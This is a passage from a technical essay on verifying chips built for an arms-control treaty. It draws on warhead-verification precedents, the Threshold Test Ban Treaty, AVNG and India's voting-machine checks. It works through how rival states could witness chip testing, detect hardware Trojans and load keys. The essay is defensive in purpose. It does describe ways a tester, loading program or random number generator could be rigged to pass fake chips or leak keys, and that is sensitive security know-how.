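The assumption that B always finds the rigging matters more than any of these numbers. If B's laboratory spotted it in only half of the rigged copies it examined, A could rig five of the ten and get one into use undetected 23% of the time. A flaw in the joint design would be in every copy, so the draw would not protect against it.

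Repeating the draw for each lot improves B's chance of finding a rigged copy. If the examined copies go back through A's certification and rejoin the pool, a single rigged copy has a 30% chance of being found in each draw and an 83% chance over five lots.

### What the procedure takes for granted

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron ban both sides from using "black boxes", meaning any physical or procedural part of the design that the other side does not fully understand. They also list 14 design principles, such as simplicity, minimal functions and documents complete enough for an outsider to build a replica. They mark only two as irrelevant to the inspecting party and two as irrelevant to the host, so the two sides mostly want the same kind of machine, and either can veto the design.

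The procedure also assumes that both governments want the agreement to work, and the three set aside the case where one does not. That is a large omission for rival states, although the random draw itself doesn't depend on goodwill. They also admit that random selection needs careful custody, which can become slow and expensive, and that "the operational practicalities are not well understood".

### Duplicate sets under the test ban

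One arms-control treaty wrote a version of this into law. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the limitation of underground nuclear weapon tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, to cap underground nuclear explosions at 150 kilotons. A new verification protocol in June 1990 let each state bring its own instruments to the other's test site to measure an explosion. The host feared that the instruments would pick up more than the size of the blast.

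The visiting state had to deliver two identical sets of the main measuring equipment in sealed containers. The host had already received technical descriptions and electrical diagrams and could object in writing to any component. At the border, the host chose one set for use and added its own seals to the visitors' seals. The two sides then opened the other set together, and the host could examine it alone for up to 30 days before returning it. The visitors could travel with the chosen set to the test site, where they had sole control of it and could run it from their own power supply. After the explosion, the host could inspect the used equipment alone for another 30 days.

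Here the visitors owned the equipment, so the host made the choice. In the Los Alamos scheme, the host has certified the equipment, so the inspecting party chooses. In both cases, the side that might have been cheated chooses.

With only two sets, a set rigged by the visitors would have had an even chance of going into use. The protocol reduced this risk for the cables that went down the hole. While the visitors watched, the host mixed the cables from both sets, dealt them at random into two new sets and chose one for use. If each set had six cables and the visitors had rigged all six in one set, the chance that all the rigged cables went into use, leaving six untampered ones for examination, was 1 in 924. Mixing did not help against a single rigged cable, which still had an even chance of going into use.

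The visitors could also send a single set of some equipment. The host then had up to 30 days alone with the instruments the visitors would use, and the visitors had five days after getting them back to certify that they worked. This is much worse for the visiting state, because a host with that much time could tamper with the instruments as well as inspect them.

The two countries had first tried out each other's measuring methods in the Joint Verification Experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says the success of those experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

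### The UK–Norway information barrier

The information barrier that Torland used in 2009 reduced a secret measurement to a pass or fail result, which protected the host but left the inspectors with almost nothing to check. The United Kingdom and Norway began developing it in 2007. They built two prototypes from one joint design, one at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Britain and the other at two Norwegian institutes.

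Each prototype had a germanium detector, which measures the energies of gamma rays, and an electronic unit that checked whether those energies matched the declared material. A green light meant the material was there, and a red light meant it was missing or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted its data. The designers used standard commercial parts in a modular layout. If an inspector asked, the host could replace a module before use and hand over the original for a thorough check. Even after use, the UK-Norway Initiative thought, inspectors could have every module except the one that had processed the data.

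The first version detected only the cobalt in the mock-up bomb. A later one checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, was above an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012 the team tested it on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, watched. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

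The team also wrote the software in two programming languages, Ada and assembly, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but another program, called a compiler, must translate it into machine code, so anyone authenticating the Ada version has to trust or check the compiler as well. Assembly language corresponds almost line by line to machine code but takes far longer to read. The team left its conclusions to later technical reports.

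By 2015 the UK-Norway Initiative had become cautious about its information barrier, calling it a research tool and saying that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. It recommended that the parties agree on a full specification of the data to collect, the analysis, the hardware and the software, and that they plan for the equipment's whole life, including its removal. The risks depend on the inspection procedure, so the parties can't settle how to authenticate a machine before they know how they will use it.

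In the 2010 exercise, the Norwegian inspectors knew too little about the room where the detector would stand to rule out a false reading caused by something in the building. Similarly, even a tester that no one has tampered with could give false readings in state A if A supplies its power, network connection and chips.

The barrier's record provides little evidence about authentication under pressure. In the 2009 exercise, the players only pretended to have authenticated and certified the equipment beforehand. *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), by NORSAR, one of the Norwegian institutes, confirms that nobody authenticated what the host supplied. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), a Norwegian scientist's review of the project, warned that authenticating and certifying equipment may be elaborate. The exercise showed that two friendly states could build such a barrier and use it in the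 field, but nobody tried to prove that a particular one was clean.

### A Russian machine for American observers

AVNG, a system for measuring plutonium, is a harder case because its builders and its audience had been Cold War enemies. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the initial design together. The United States then paid for the system, and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built and demonstrated it, according to *AVNG*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory bibliography of the project. *Testing the AVNG* describes lights that showed whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than two kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

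*AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the designers tried to make those lights believable. The machine had an open mode, in which a screen displayed the full measurement of an unclassified object, and a secure mode, in which only the lights worked. Good results in the open mode would be evidence about the secure mode only if the machine worked the same way in both. The designers therefore used one computer to make the measurements and another to control the mode and the display. Data could pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer could not tell which mode it was in and ran the same calculation in both.

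The Russians demonstrated AVNG to American observers at VNIIEF over three days in June 2009. The observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area and followed the work by telephone, then watched video of it in the afternoon. To check that the video was fresh, they asked the operators to smile and wave at chosen moments, and each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's video. They also chose which plutonium standard the operators would measure next. Once they asked for a calibration with an empty container in place of the one with radioactive sources, and the displays changed accordingly.

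These checks linked the film to that day and the readings to the choices made. They couldn't rule out a hidden function that would act only on an object measured later, because the observers never took a machine home. MacArthur and his colleagues later wrote that the project had explored some of the problems of joint development but was not a true case of it. Thron and his co-authors claim only that many partial measures together raised confidence.

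### Hardware from one side, firmware from the other

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, have tried dividing the machine between the parties. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) starts from an older American design that separates a "red" side, which handles secret measurements, from a "black" side, which communicates the harmless result. In the new version, the host supplies the red hardware, the inspecting party supplies the firmware (the permanent software that runs on it), and each party brings its own black side.

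The host supplies the hardware and knows it has no hidden transmitter, while the inspecting party supplies the program and knows it does the right calculation. But the host could have built the hardware to run a correct program wrongly, and the inspecting party could have written the program to hide secret data in the pattern of its results. The second trick is easier to find because the host can read the program before it runs.

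### What this means for a chip tester

A commercial chip tester is far more complicated than any of these systems. It may have hundreds of signal channels, custom chips on its cards and a lot of proprietary software. Few makers would give two governments the documents needed to copy it. Much of it is a black box, in the Los Alamos sense, to everyone except its maker. The UK government wants verification equipment that can perform only the agreed tasks, but a commercial tester will perform any task it is programmed to do.

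In other respects chips are easier to inspect than warheads. If the chip's design is public, most of the results need no information barrier, and both states can record every signal and response. Joint functional testing is also simpler. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron could not see how to put a trusted plutonium standard into a detector without the host knowing which standard it was. With chips, B can bring sealed samples, some good and some with known faults, and run them through a newly chosen tester in an order that A doesn't know.

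Duplication works best for small parts. If a tester costs $1 million, ten copies cost $10 million, and three of them would have to be shipped abroad and back as freight. MacArthur and colleagues recommended in 2010 that parties choose at random among modules, as long as the modules are large enough to keep track of. Their example was a neutron detector made of six slabs, and a tester can be divided in much the same way.

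| Part of the tester | What tampering could do | How the two states could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument cards | Falsify signals or responses, or record them | Buy identical cards, mix them among the machines and take some home |
| Socket board, which joins the chip to the cards | Hide a component that answers in place of the chip | Design it jointly, make many copies and cut some open |
| Control computer | Run altered software | Use an ordinary computer with no network connection, and load it from a copy that both states hold |
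| Test program | Recognise swapped chips and pass them | Both states read the source code, translate it separately with the same compiler and compare the results |
| Handler | Put a failed chip in the pass tray | Choose a model with a visible path, and compare tray counts with the log |
| Power supply | Carry hidden signals in or out | Let the inspecting party bring its own supply |

The full Los Alamos procedure costs least when used on the socket board. If a board costs $5,000, ten cost $50,000, and B could examine five instead of three. The site needs spares anyway because boards and sockets wear out.

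A simpler tester would remove more of the problem than duplicates would. If a verification chip can test much of its own circuitry, its tester needs fewer channels, and a joint team could build one from standard parts. This tester would be worse than a commercial one at measuring speed and electrical margins, so some faulty chips would get through. The test firm could catch most of those by running its own commercial tester first. The joint tester could then check whether the commercial one had altered anything, provided it can read the relevant settings.

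The third option is to run every chip through two testers in a row, one from each state, and ship only the chips that pass both. Neither state then has to trust the other's machine. If A swapped 20 dice and rigged its own tester to pass them, B's tester would still catch about 18 at the nine-in-ten rate assumed earlier. Each tester would take about 42 hours to test the 10,400 chips at 250 an hour. The second could start as soon as the first trays were ready, so testing the lot twice would take only a little longer than testing it once. The extra post would need about four more inspectors from each state.

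The two testers would sometimes give different results even if neither state had tampered with them. If borderline chips cause a disagreement over one chip in 500, the lot would produce about 21 such disputes, roughly as many as the swapped dice would. Retesting the disputed chips on both machines should show which are borderline, since a borderline chip's result will often change, while a swapped die will keep failing on B's tester. Because a chip must pass on both machines, either state could also waste good chips by setting its tester too strictly, so the states would have to agree on the limits beforehand.

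Testing each chip on two machines, one from each state, helps prevent false passes but increases the risk of tampering, because either machine could alter the chip or record its secrets. Each state would also want its own machine to go last. A coin toss for each tray could settle the order, but the machine must not be able to detect whether a chip has already been through the other one, which is the principle behind AVNG's one-way link. It would be safer to prevent both machines from writing to the chip's permanent memory. If changing that memory requires a separate voltage, the socket boards could leave the contact that supplies it unconnected.

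One machine must still write the chip's identity and settings. This takes far less equipment than a full test, so the machine could be a small, jointly designed box, built in ten copies, that the states put through all six Los Alamos steps. The same design might also suit loading keys later.

Even this box would depend on parts that neither state can fully inspect. Designers of small electronic instruments often use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) examines how a buyer could verify that such a chip is free of Trojans, and treats this as an open challenge. If every box used the same type of chip, a Trojan in that type would be in all ten copies. A and B could make such a Trojan harder to plant by each buying half the chips from ordinary distributors, without saying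 what they are for, and mixing the two halves before assembly. They could also build five boxes around one maker's chip and five around another's, though B would then have to examine some of each.

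## Running the final test in front of both sides

Once both states accept the tester, the lot can be brought into the room. Suppose the 10,400 chips arrive from the packaging firm in 26 sealed cases, each with four trays of 100. At the rate assumed earlier, testing them takes about 42 hours, or nearly two days of round-the-clock work.

Before any case comes in, both witnesses search the room. In the 2009 warhead exercise, the inspectors swept the area for stray radioactive material, then monitored every person, tool and container entering or leaving, apart from the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) found the sweeping very time-consuming. A detector can't pick up a chip from across a room, and a person can carry one in a shoe, so the witnesses have to look inside cupboards, bins and the handler, and guards have to search everyone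 who enters or leaves.

### The script

The work could then go as follows:

1. The witnesses check the number on each case's seal against the packaging firm's list, photograph the seal and watch the operator cut it.
2. Each witness counts the chips separately and writes down a total before hearing the other's.
3. They confirm the test program by comparing its hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the one that both states agreed.
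4. The tester runs a few chips that both states know to be good. B then mixes in some faulty chips that only B can recognise.
5. The operator tests the lot, and the tester logs every chip's identity number, measurements and result.
6. Both witnesses sign the log, and each keeps a copy.
7. The passing chips go into one cage and the rejects into another. Each cage has two locks, one from each state.

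The hash in step 3 is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file of any length. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file changes nearly all of them. Both states' engineers have already read the source code and translated it separately, so each witness arrives with the expected string on paper.

A tired witness may compare only the first eight characters of the hash. Eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, and an ordinary graphics card can try that many doctored files within minutes, so the witnesses need to read out all 64. They also shouldn't let the tester's own computer calculate the hash, because altered software could print the string they expect. It is safer to hash a disc that both states hold and load the program from it. The witnesses would still have to trust the tester to run the program it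 loaded.

Test firms may keep the test program, the pass limits and the table that matches results to trays in separate files. An unaltered program with a doctored tray table would put failed chips among the passes, so the hash has to cover all three files.

The faulty samples in step 4 help show whether the operator tests every chip. Suppose B adds 20 chips with known faults, taken from an earlier lot's rejects, and keeps their identity numbers in a sealed envelope. If the operator skips a random tenth of the lot and records passes for it, the chance that at least one sample gets a false pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the operator skips only 40 chips, as in the earlier example, the chance is about 7%. Timing the test won't help much either, because skipping 40 chips saves less than ten minutes in 42 hours.

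A small cheat like that is easier to find in the log. Measured currents and voltages differ slightly from chip to chip, so 40 records copied from other chips would stand out as exact duplicates. A careful forger would alter the last digits, and B's specialists would then have to look for subtler patterns.

One signature after 42 hours is weak evidence, because nobody will remember individual trays by then. The witnesses could sign after every tray instead. The tester could also include the hash of each tray's record in the next record, so that if someone later changed a record, it would no longer match the hash stored after it. In 2009 both sides signed the record and held the measurements jointly until Torland, the host, released them for use outside the secure area. Most results from a chip with a public design don't need that delay.

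| Step | What B's witness watches | What A's witness watches | One act that would defeat the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the cases | Seal numbers, and the trays from case to table | The same, and that B's witness touches no chip | Someone swaps chips before the cases arrive |
| Checking the program | The disc, from its sealed bag to the tester | That B's computer connects to nothing else | The operator loads another program afterwards |
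| Adding faulty samples | That nobody at the tester sees where they go | That exactly 20 chips go in | A's witness tells the operator where they are |
| Testing | Trays entering and leaving the handler, and every stoppage | That B's witness stays away from the controls | Someone swaps a tray during a stoppage |
| Signing the log | That the copy matches the running totals | The same | The tester's software writes false results |
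| Locking up | The path from handler to cage, and B's own lock | The path, and A's own lock | Someone has a second key to B's lock |

A swap between the handler and the cage is especially damaging, because the substitute chips never go through the test. Reading each identity number again at the cage would catch a careless swap, but a good copy would have the right number. The path should be short and in plain view, and no tray should wait on a side table.

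### Closing the count

When the last tray comes out, the witnesses use the numbers in the envelope to find B's 20 samples and remove them from the reject cage. They then count 10,050 passing chips and 340 rejects. The total is 10,390, ten short of the expected 10,400. If they had left the samples in, the total would have been 10,410, and they would have thought they had ten chips too many.

The log has results for 10,393 chips from the lot, with 10,050 passes and 343 failures. Three chips therefore failed but never reached the cage, and seven never reached the tester. Comparing the logged identity numbers with the list from wafer test should show which seven. However, some failed chips cannot report a number. If 30 of the 343 cannot, the comparison leaves 37 candidates for the seven that were never tested. A serial number printed on each package before the test would solve this.

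Suppose the witnesses find the three failed chips in a tray inside the handler that holds chips for retesting. The handler's record shows a jam at 3:10 on the second night. A technician had removed six chips with bent contacts and left them in a cup. The seventh chip is stuck in a pocket of an input tray that everyone thought was empty.

| | Count by hand | Tester's log | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
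| Passed | 10,050 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| Failed or rejected | 340 | 343 | 350 |
| Missing | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 10,400 | 10,400 | 10,400 |

All ten become rejects, including the chip from the input tray, which might well have passed the test. Under a rule that any chip found off the agreed path counts as a reject, nobody gains a usable chip by letting one go missing for an hour.

The cup is the worrying part because an operator can jam a handler at will. After the 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom noted several moments when the host could have diverted material. They doubted that a host would take the risk, since it could not have predicted those moments and they were unlikely to recur. A jam can be planned and repeated, so the witnesses should treat it like the opening of a case, with both present and the removed chips counted before anyone restarts the machine.

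Counting after every tray would have revealed the gap within half an hour. If a count takes two minutes, 104 counts add about three and a half hours to the run. The extra time seems worthwhile, at least until the two states have completed a few lots without incident.

A may ask to ship the 10,050 passing chips while the search goes on, since the log has a good record for each of them. B has two reasons to refuse. First, a gap means that the count or the log is wrong somewhere, and until the witnesses know where, the records of the other chips are in doubt too. Errors can also partly cancel out in the totals, so ten missing chips could mean that someone took out 30 and put in 20 others. Second, as long as nobody has taken anything through the door, the missing chips must still be in the room. After the lot has left, they could be anywhere, and the host has little reason to keep looking.

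If the search fails, the states could strike the missing chips' identity numbers from the registry, so that no data centre could use those chips under the treaty. Somebody could still practise attacks on them, however. The joint panel that rules on inspectors' objections could decide whether to release the lot.

### What a pass proves

A test program checks chips for manufacturing defects. Engineers start from the intended circuit, list the ways a wire or transistor could fail, and choose signals that would expose each failure. A pass shows that the parts tested worked correctly at that moment, at that temperature and on that tester. The program will also catch most crude substitutes, because a different design usually produces different outputs.

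The engineers' list doesn't include extra circuitry, so no test signal targets it. A hardware Trojan can leave the chip working normally until it receives a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular value of a 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values to try. A tester trying a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all, but each chip spends only 14.4 seconds on the tester.

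Whoever plants the Trojan may also know what the test contains. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues point out in *ToSHI* that foundries have full access to a chip's layout files and test patterns, and that no independent body vouches for the dice they make. B can keep some tests secret until the day of the test, but they will still cover only a few of an enormous number of possible inputs.

Looking at the circuit doesn't settle everything either. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied public electron-microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every generation they found standard building blocks that do different jobs but look the same. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. Better image processing removed only some of the confusion, so they attribute it mainly to the set of building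 blocks. They did not test whether electrical measurements could tell the blocks apart, but they expect that to be very hard.

Their remedy would have to come long before final test. Designers can find the look-alike blocks in advance and avoid using them, with little increase in chip area or loss of speed. A and B could require this in the verification chip's design.

### Screening chips by their power use

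A chip's power use varies slightly with the operations it performs, so extra activity may show up there even when all the chip's answers are right. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) tried measuring power use as a cheap check between ordinary testing and cutting chips open, and they suggest doing it right after final test.

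The researchers took a common microcontroller, a small general-purpose chip, and recorded its power use 2,000 times while it encrypted data with its normal firmware. They trained a neural network to recognize normal power use from 1,600 of those recordings and used the other 400 to set the alarm threshold. The training data included no examples of tampering. They then loaded altered firmware and made another 2,000 recordings, followed by 1,000 for each of the four alterations on its own.

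| Alteration | Recordings flagged at 1% false alarms | Recordings flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra work on a rare input | 100% | 100% |
| One wrong bit in each output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Added delay after the encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Hidden command that the test never used | 0% | 0% |

The screen completely missed the hidden command, which is the most relevant case for a treaty chip. The researchers expected this and included the command as a control, because the screen can only test code that runs during the measurement. For the same reason, a Trojan in the silicon that stays inactive throughout the test would be hard to detect.

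None of the 1,000 recordings with the hidden command set off the 5% alarm, which is also suspicious. Even if they had been indistinguishable from normal recordings, about 50 should have set it off by chance. The firmware with all four alterations also set off fewer alarms than the firmware with only the delay. Something besides the tampering, such as a small drift in the equipment, may have differed between the recordings, and it could have raised the good scores as well as lowered the bad one.

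All the recordings came from one chip in one session, and the tampering was in the firmware, not the silicon. The researchers say they need more chips and sessions before the results generalize. In a real lot, chips differ slightly from one another, and the screen would have to distinguish that variation from tampering.

Even if the headline figures held for the example lot, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of the 10,050 passing chips. Discarding them would leave the shipment about 100 chips short of the planned 10,000. If 20 of the passing chips were altered, the screen would catch about 19 of them at the best headline rate, but only ten or eleven if the alteration were as slight as the wrong bit. Repeating the measurement would clear chips flagged because of random noise, but not good chips that are merely unusual.

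The attacker in the study doesn't know the exact inputs or the alarm threshold, but State A would help run the screen, so B would have to choose the inputs at random on the day. The screen's network also has to be trained on genuine chips. If every chip from the foundry contains the same Trojan, the network will be trained to classify it as normal.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and concludes that none protects a chip well enough on its own. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips, and verification by neutral third parties.

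### The initialisation problem

The warhead exercises had the same problem. At the end of the 2009 visit, the inspectors reported high confidence that the objects Torland had declared as an Odin bomb had moved through the dismantlement process as described. Their information barrier had given the right answer all four times they used it. But Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that none of the inspectors' checks could confirm that the object, which was actually a mock-up, was an Odin bomb.

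Seals, cameras and counts can show that an item hasn't changed since custody began, but not that it was genuine at the start. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem". The inspectors tried to fill the gap with documents about the bomb's history. The two countries concluded that such documents have limited value unless they are tied to measurements, and left the problem unsolved.

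Custody of the chip lot begins when the operator cuts the first seal. From then on, B's witness can confirm that the chips in the cages are the ones from the cases. If the packaging firm had put 20 false dice into those cases, custody would not reveal them. Sending witnesses to the packaging firm would start custody at the delivery of the wafers, and sending them to the foundry would start it at the design files, but someone would still have handled the item before then.

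Chips have one advantage over warheads here. If the verification chip's design is public, B can take some of the chips apart and compare them with the drawings, which Torland could not let foreign inspectors do with a bomb. The 50 chips set aside for destructive examination are for this purpose, and they give B a measurement to go with the paperwork. The identity numbers also link the chips to the paperwork, but more weakly. The numbers that the tester reads should all be on the list from wafer test, but whoever can write a number into a genuine die can probably write the same one into a fake.

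Comparing a chip with its design can't reveal flaws in the design itself, so both states depend on the people who reviewed the design to have caught them.

### Rival parties and India's voting machines

India routinely has rivals witness checks on its chip-based voting machines, on a very large scale. Each machine consists of a ballot unit with a button for each candidate, a control unit that counts the votes, and a printer that shows each voter a paper slip for seven seconds before the slip drops into a sealed box. Two state-owned companies, Bharat Electronics and the Electronics Corporation of India, make the machines.

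The companies' engineers check every machine before an election, usually months ahead, and all recognised parties are invited to send representatives. The Election Commission of India's *Manual on Electronic Voting Machine* (2023) describes a procedure much like the script above. The hall has one door, where everyone who enters passes through a metal detector and is searched, and visitors leave their phones outside. Cameras broadcast the work to election officials. The engineers open the cabinets of the ballot and control units in front of the party representatives and look for parts that don't belong. They cast six votes on each of the 16 buttons and compare the electronic count with the paper slips.

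The representatives can then pick 5% of the machines for longer mock polls of 500, 1,000 or 1,200 votes, and may cast the votes themselves. Machines that pass get a green sticker, and rejects get a red one that gives the reason. Engineers and party representatives sign a numbered pink seal across the control unit's cabinet, and the parties may write down the number. The machines then go into a guarded strong room. The manual requires warehouses to have two locks, with a different officer holding the keys to each.

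Nobody may repair the electronics in the hall, so rejected units go back to the factory. The same checks were under way in Uttar Pradesh and Goa in September 2026, according to The Pioneer's *As EC prepares for assembly polls, UP, Goa initiate first level checks* (2026). Punjab planned to begin on 12 November and webcast from all 23 locations, according to Prokerala's *First-level checking of EVMs, VVPAT machines in Punjab on Nov 12* (2026).

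Only the manufacturers' engineers may run the tests. The right to attend is of little use to a party that has nobody to send. If no party, or only one, attends for three days, the officials send a written reminder.

The best-known technical criticism came in 2010 from a team that included Hari Prasad, Alex Halderman and Rop Gonggrijp. They examined a real machine of an earlier model, which an anonymous source had given them, and showed that someone with brief access could make it display false totals or change the votes in its memory. They also argued that nobody could read the program back out of the chips to check it, so a change made before the chips left the factory would be very hard to find, which is the initialisation problem again. The paper slips came into use later, from 2013.

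Campaigners asked India's Supreme Court to order a return to paper ballots, or at least a full count of the paper slips that voting machines print. They alleged only that someone could rig the machines, not that anyone had. In *Association for Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India*, Justice Sanjiv Khanna (2024) refused both requests. He accepted that the manufacturers burn the program into memory that nobody can rewrite. He also reasoned that they can't know in advance which button a candidate will get, since officials settle that only 10 to 15 days before the vote. The campaigners' lawyers disputed the first point. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Dismisses Pleas Seeking Return To Paper Ballot* reports their argument that the chip also contains flash memory, which can always be rewritten.

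The paper slips were the court's strongest evidence. Officials had compared more than 40 million slips from 41,629 randomly chosen machines with the electronic count and found one mismatch. It came from a polling station where the officer in charge had forgotten to delete the mock-poll votes, the same mistake as leaving B's 20 faulty samples in the count. These figures make large-scale cheating in the count look very unlikely. A verification chip has no equivalent of the paper slip, because no person sees each computation and confirms that the chip recorded it correctly.

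The court did order one new check, described in LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Judgment On EVM-VVPAT Verification* (2024). The candidates who come second and third may ask, within seven days of the result, for the manufacturers' engineers to examine the memory chips in 5% of the machines in each assembly constituency. The candidate who asks pays for the check and gets a refund if the engineers find tampering.

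The Election Commission's first procedure tested how the machines behaved instead of checking their memory directly. According to Drishti IAS's *ECI to Verify Microcontrollers of EVMs*, it called for a mock poll of up to 1,400 votes per machine and treated a match with the paper slips as proof that nobody had altered the memory. But a machine accepts up to 1,500 votes on polling day, so a program that misbehaved only after the 1,400th vote would pass. The Supreme Court of India's *Sarv Mitter versus Election Commission of India* (2025) lists, for January 2025, a petition asking for a policy on checking the original memory itself.

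New instructions followed in June 2025, and the state of Maharashtra completed its checks that July. The Election Commission of India's *EVMs are tamper proof* (2025) reports that engineers examined 31 control units, 31 printers and 48 ballot units from ten constituencies. All passed a diagnostic test of the memory. For 24 of the 31 sets, candidates also asked for a mock poll, and every count matched. Eight of the ten candidates who had applied came to watch.

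The title of that notice overstates the results. If one machine in a hundred had been altered, a random sample of 31 would have had a 73% chance of missing every altered machine, although candidates presumably chose the machines they trusted least. The engineers who certified the memory worked for the company that made the machines. News Today's *EVM reliability test underway, Says Election Officer Sameeran* (2026) reported that further checks were in progress in Chennai in July 2026, on machines from 14 polling stations that a candidate had chosen.

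The argument has since moved to who should do the testing. In October 2026 Priyank Kharge, the home minister of Karnataka, said that political parties lack the skill to test such a system. Webindia123's *EVM security cannot be settled in Keshav Kunj* (2026) reports that he wants a court-supervised technical audit and an open invitation to security researchers to attack the machines, and that he has offered state money for it. The Election Commission points to its existing safeguards and to a 2017 challenge that invited parties to try to tamper with machines. Two parties expressed interest, but neither went through with it.

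The 2017 challenge required the parties to work within the Commission's prescribed safeguards, so it tested the procedures and the machines together. Aarne and Petrie go further by inviting attacks on the production process. For the example lot, B would also need the right to bring its own engineers and instruments, read the chips' permanent program and compare it with the agreed one. In 2023, India's Supreme Court turned down a request for an independent audit of the voting machines' source code, calling it a policy matter for the Election Commission.

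## Loading keys and closing test access

After the count, the 10,050 passing chips sit in a double-locked cage, still without keys. Loading a key takes seconds per chip, but it is the most sensitive step at the site. Someone who cuts a chip open has a chance of finding a swapped die or a hardware Trojan. *ZTEE*, a study of chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, points out that copying a key leaves no mark on the chip, and anyone with the copy can forge that chip's reports. Private keys of a common type are 32 bytes long, so copies of all 10,050 would take up 322 kilobytes, about as much as a small photograph.

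### Three ways to give a chip its key

Many manufacturers inject the key from outside. In OpenTitan's version, a server on the factory floor has a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. The chip makes a temporary key pair and sends out the public half. The server generates the chip's secrets and encrypts them so that only this chip can read them. The tester passes the encrypted secrets to the chip, which decrypts and stores them.

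The encryption keeps the secrets from the test firm but not from whoever controls the server. B's witness would see a box, a cable and a pass result whether or not the box was saving every key. Flashbots rejects injection for this reason.

The chip can instead generate its own secrets and send out a public key, and the server signs a certificate for that key. B can record everything that crosses the cable, but still has to trust the chip's random number generator and the program that runs it.

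A rigged generator could draw its keys from a limited set that A can recompute. Comparing the public keys of all 10,050 chips would have a 95% chance of revealing a duplicate if the set held 16.8 million keys, but only a 0.005% chance if it held a trillion. A could still try a trillion keys in about 17 minutes at a billion a second.

The loading program is a risk because it handles the secret root key. In OpenTitan's *manuf testplan*, software takes random data from the generator, writes it into permanent memory as the root key and then locks that memory. An altered program could send out a copy of the key before the lock. Under the same plan, the chip also exports a token that can later reopen its debug access, encrypted so that only the designer can read it. With the suggested encryption, the exported package is 384 bytes that look random, which is enough to hide the 96-byte root key. No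 witness could tell whether the package held the token or the key. A treaty chip should therefore send out only its identity number, its public key and a check value that the loading box can recompute, all of which the witnesses can check.

The third method adds random numbers from both states to the chip's own. Suppose the chip picks a secret number *c*, state A picks *a* and state B picks *b*, and the private key is *k* = *c* + *a* + *b*. In elliptic-curve cryptography, which many security chips use, the public key is *k* times a fixed point *G*, and

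*kG* = *cG* + *aG* + *bG*

The sum of the private numbers wraps round at a fixed large value. Everyone can check that the four public values add up, so B knows that its number went into the key. The chip must send out *cG* before it receives *a* and *b*, because an altered chip could otherwise choose a *c* that cancels them out.

A would have to learn both *c* and *b* to work out the private key. Neither state has to trust the other to delete anything, which is the main advantage over injection. But B has to get *b* into the chip without A seeing it. Encrypting *b* with the chip's temporary key won't protect it if A rigged the generator, because the same generator made that key. So B's witness would need to deliver *b* from a separate unit with its own cable, and A would want to check that unit as thoroughly as any other equipment.

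| Method | What B's witness can see | What B has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The box, the cable and encrypted traffic | That nobody keeps a copy of the keys |
| Generation inside the chip | Everything the chip sends out | The random number generator and the loading program |
| Combination | The same, and that B's number went into the key | That A didn't intercept B's number |

With all three methods, B also has to trust that the finished chip won't leak its key later. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and a Trojan could choose those numbers so that an accomplice can work out the key from the signatures.

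Caliptra already has four eight-byte slots for outside random input, which CHIPS Alliance calls "field entropy" and which can be filled after manufacture. If each state filled two slots, it would contribute 128 random bits, too many for anyone to guess the value. The sum check would still not work unless the designers changed how the chip forms its keys.

Flashbots suggests generating the key as late as possible, perhaps when the operator receives the chip, because up to ten parties may handle the chip before then. Flashbots would also pair the random number generator with a circuit that derives a second key from tiny manufacturing differences. For a treaty chip, generating the key that late would mean sending witnesses to every data centre that received a case of chips.

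### The list that both states sign

The private key never has to leave the chip, so the witnesses only need to agree on a list of public keys. Each row would hold a chip's identity number, its printed serial number and its public key. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a 256-bit identity number that is unique to each chip. For 10,050 chips, the list would take up about a megabyte.

Each state's computer builds its own copy of the list from what the chips send out. At the end, both witnesses calculate the hash of their copy and read all 64 characters aloud. If the hashes match, each state signs the hash. The list must have exactly as many rows as there are chips, since an extra row could belong to a chip that doesn't exist, with its private key stored on an ordinary computer.

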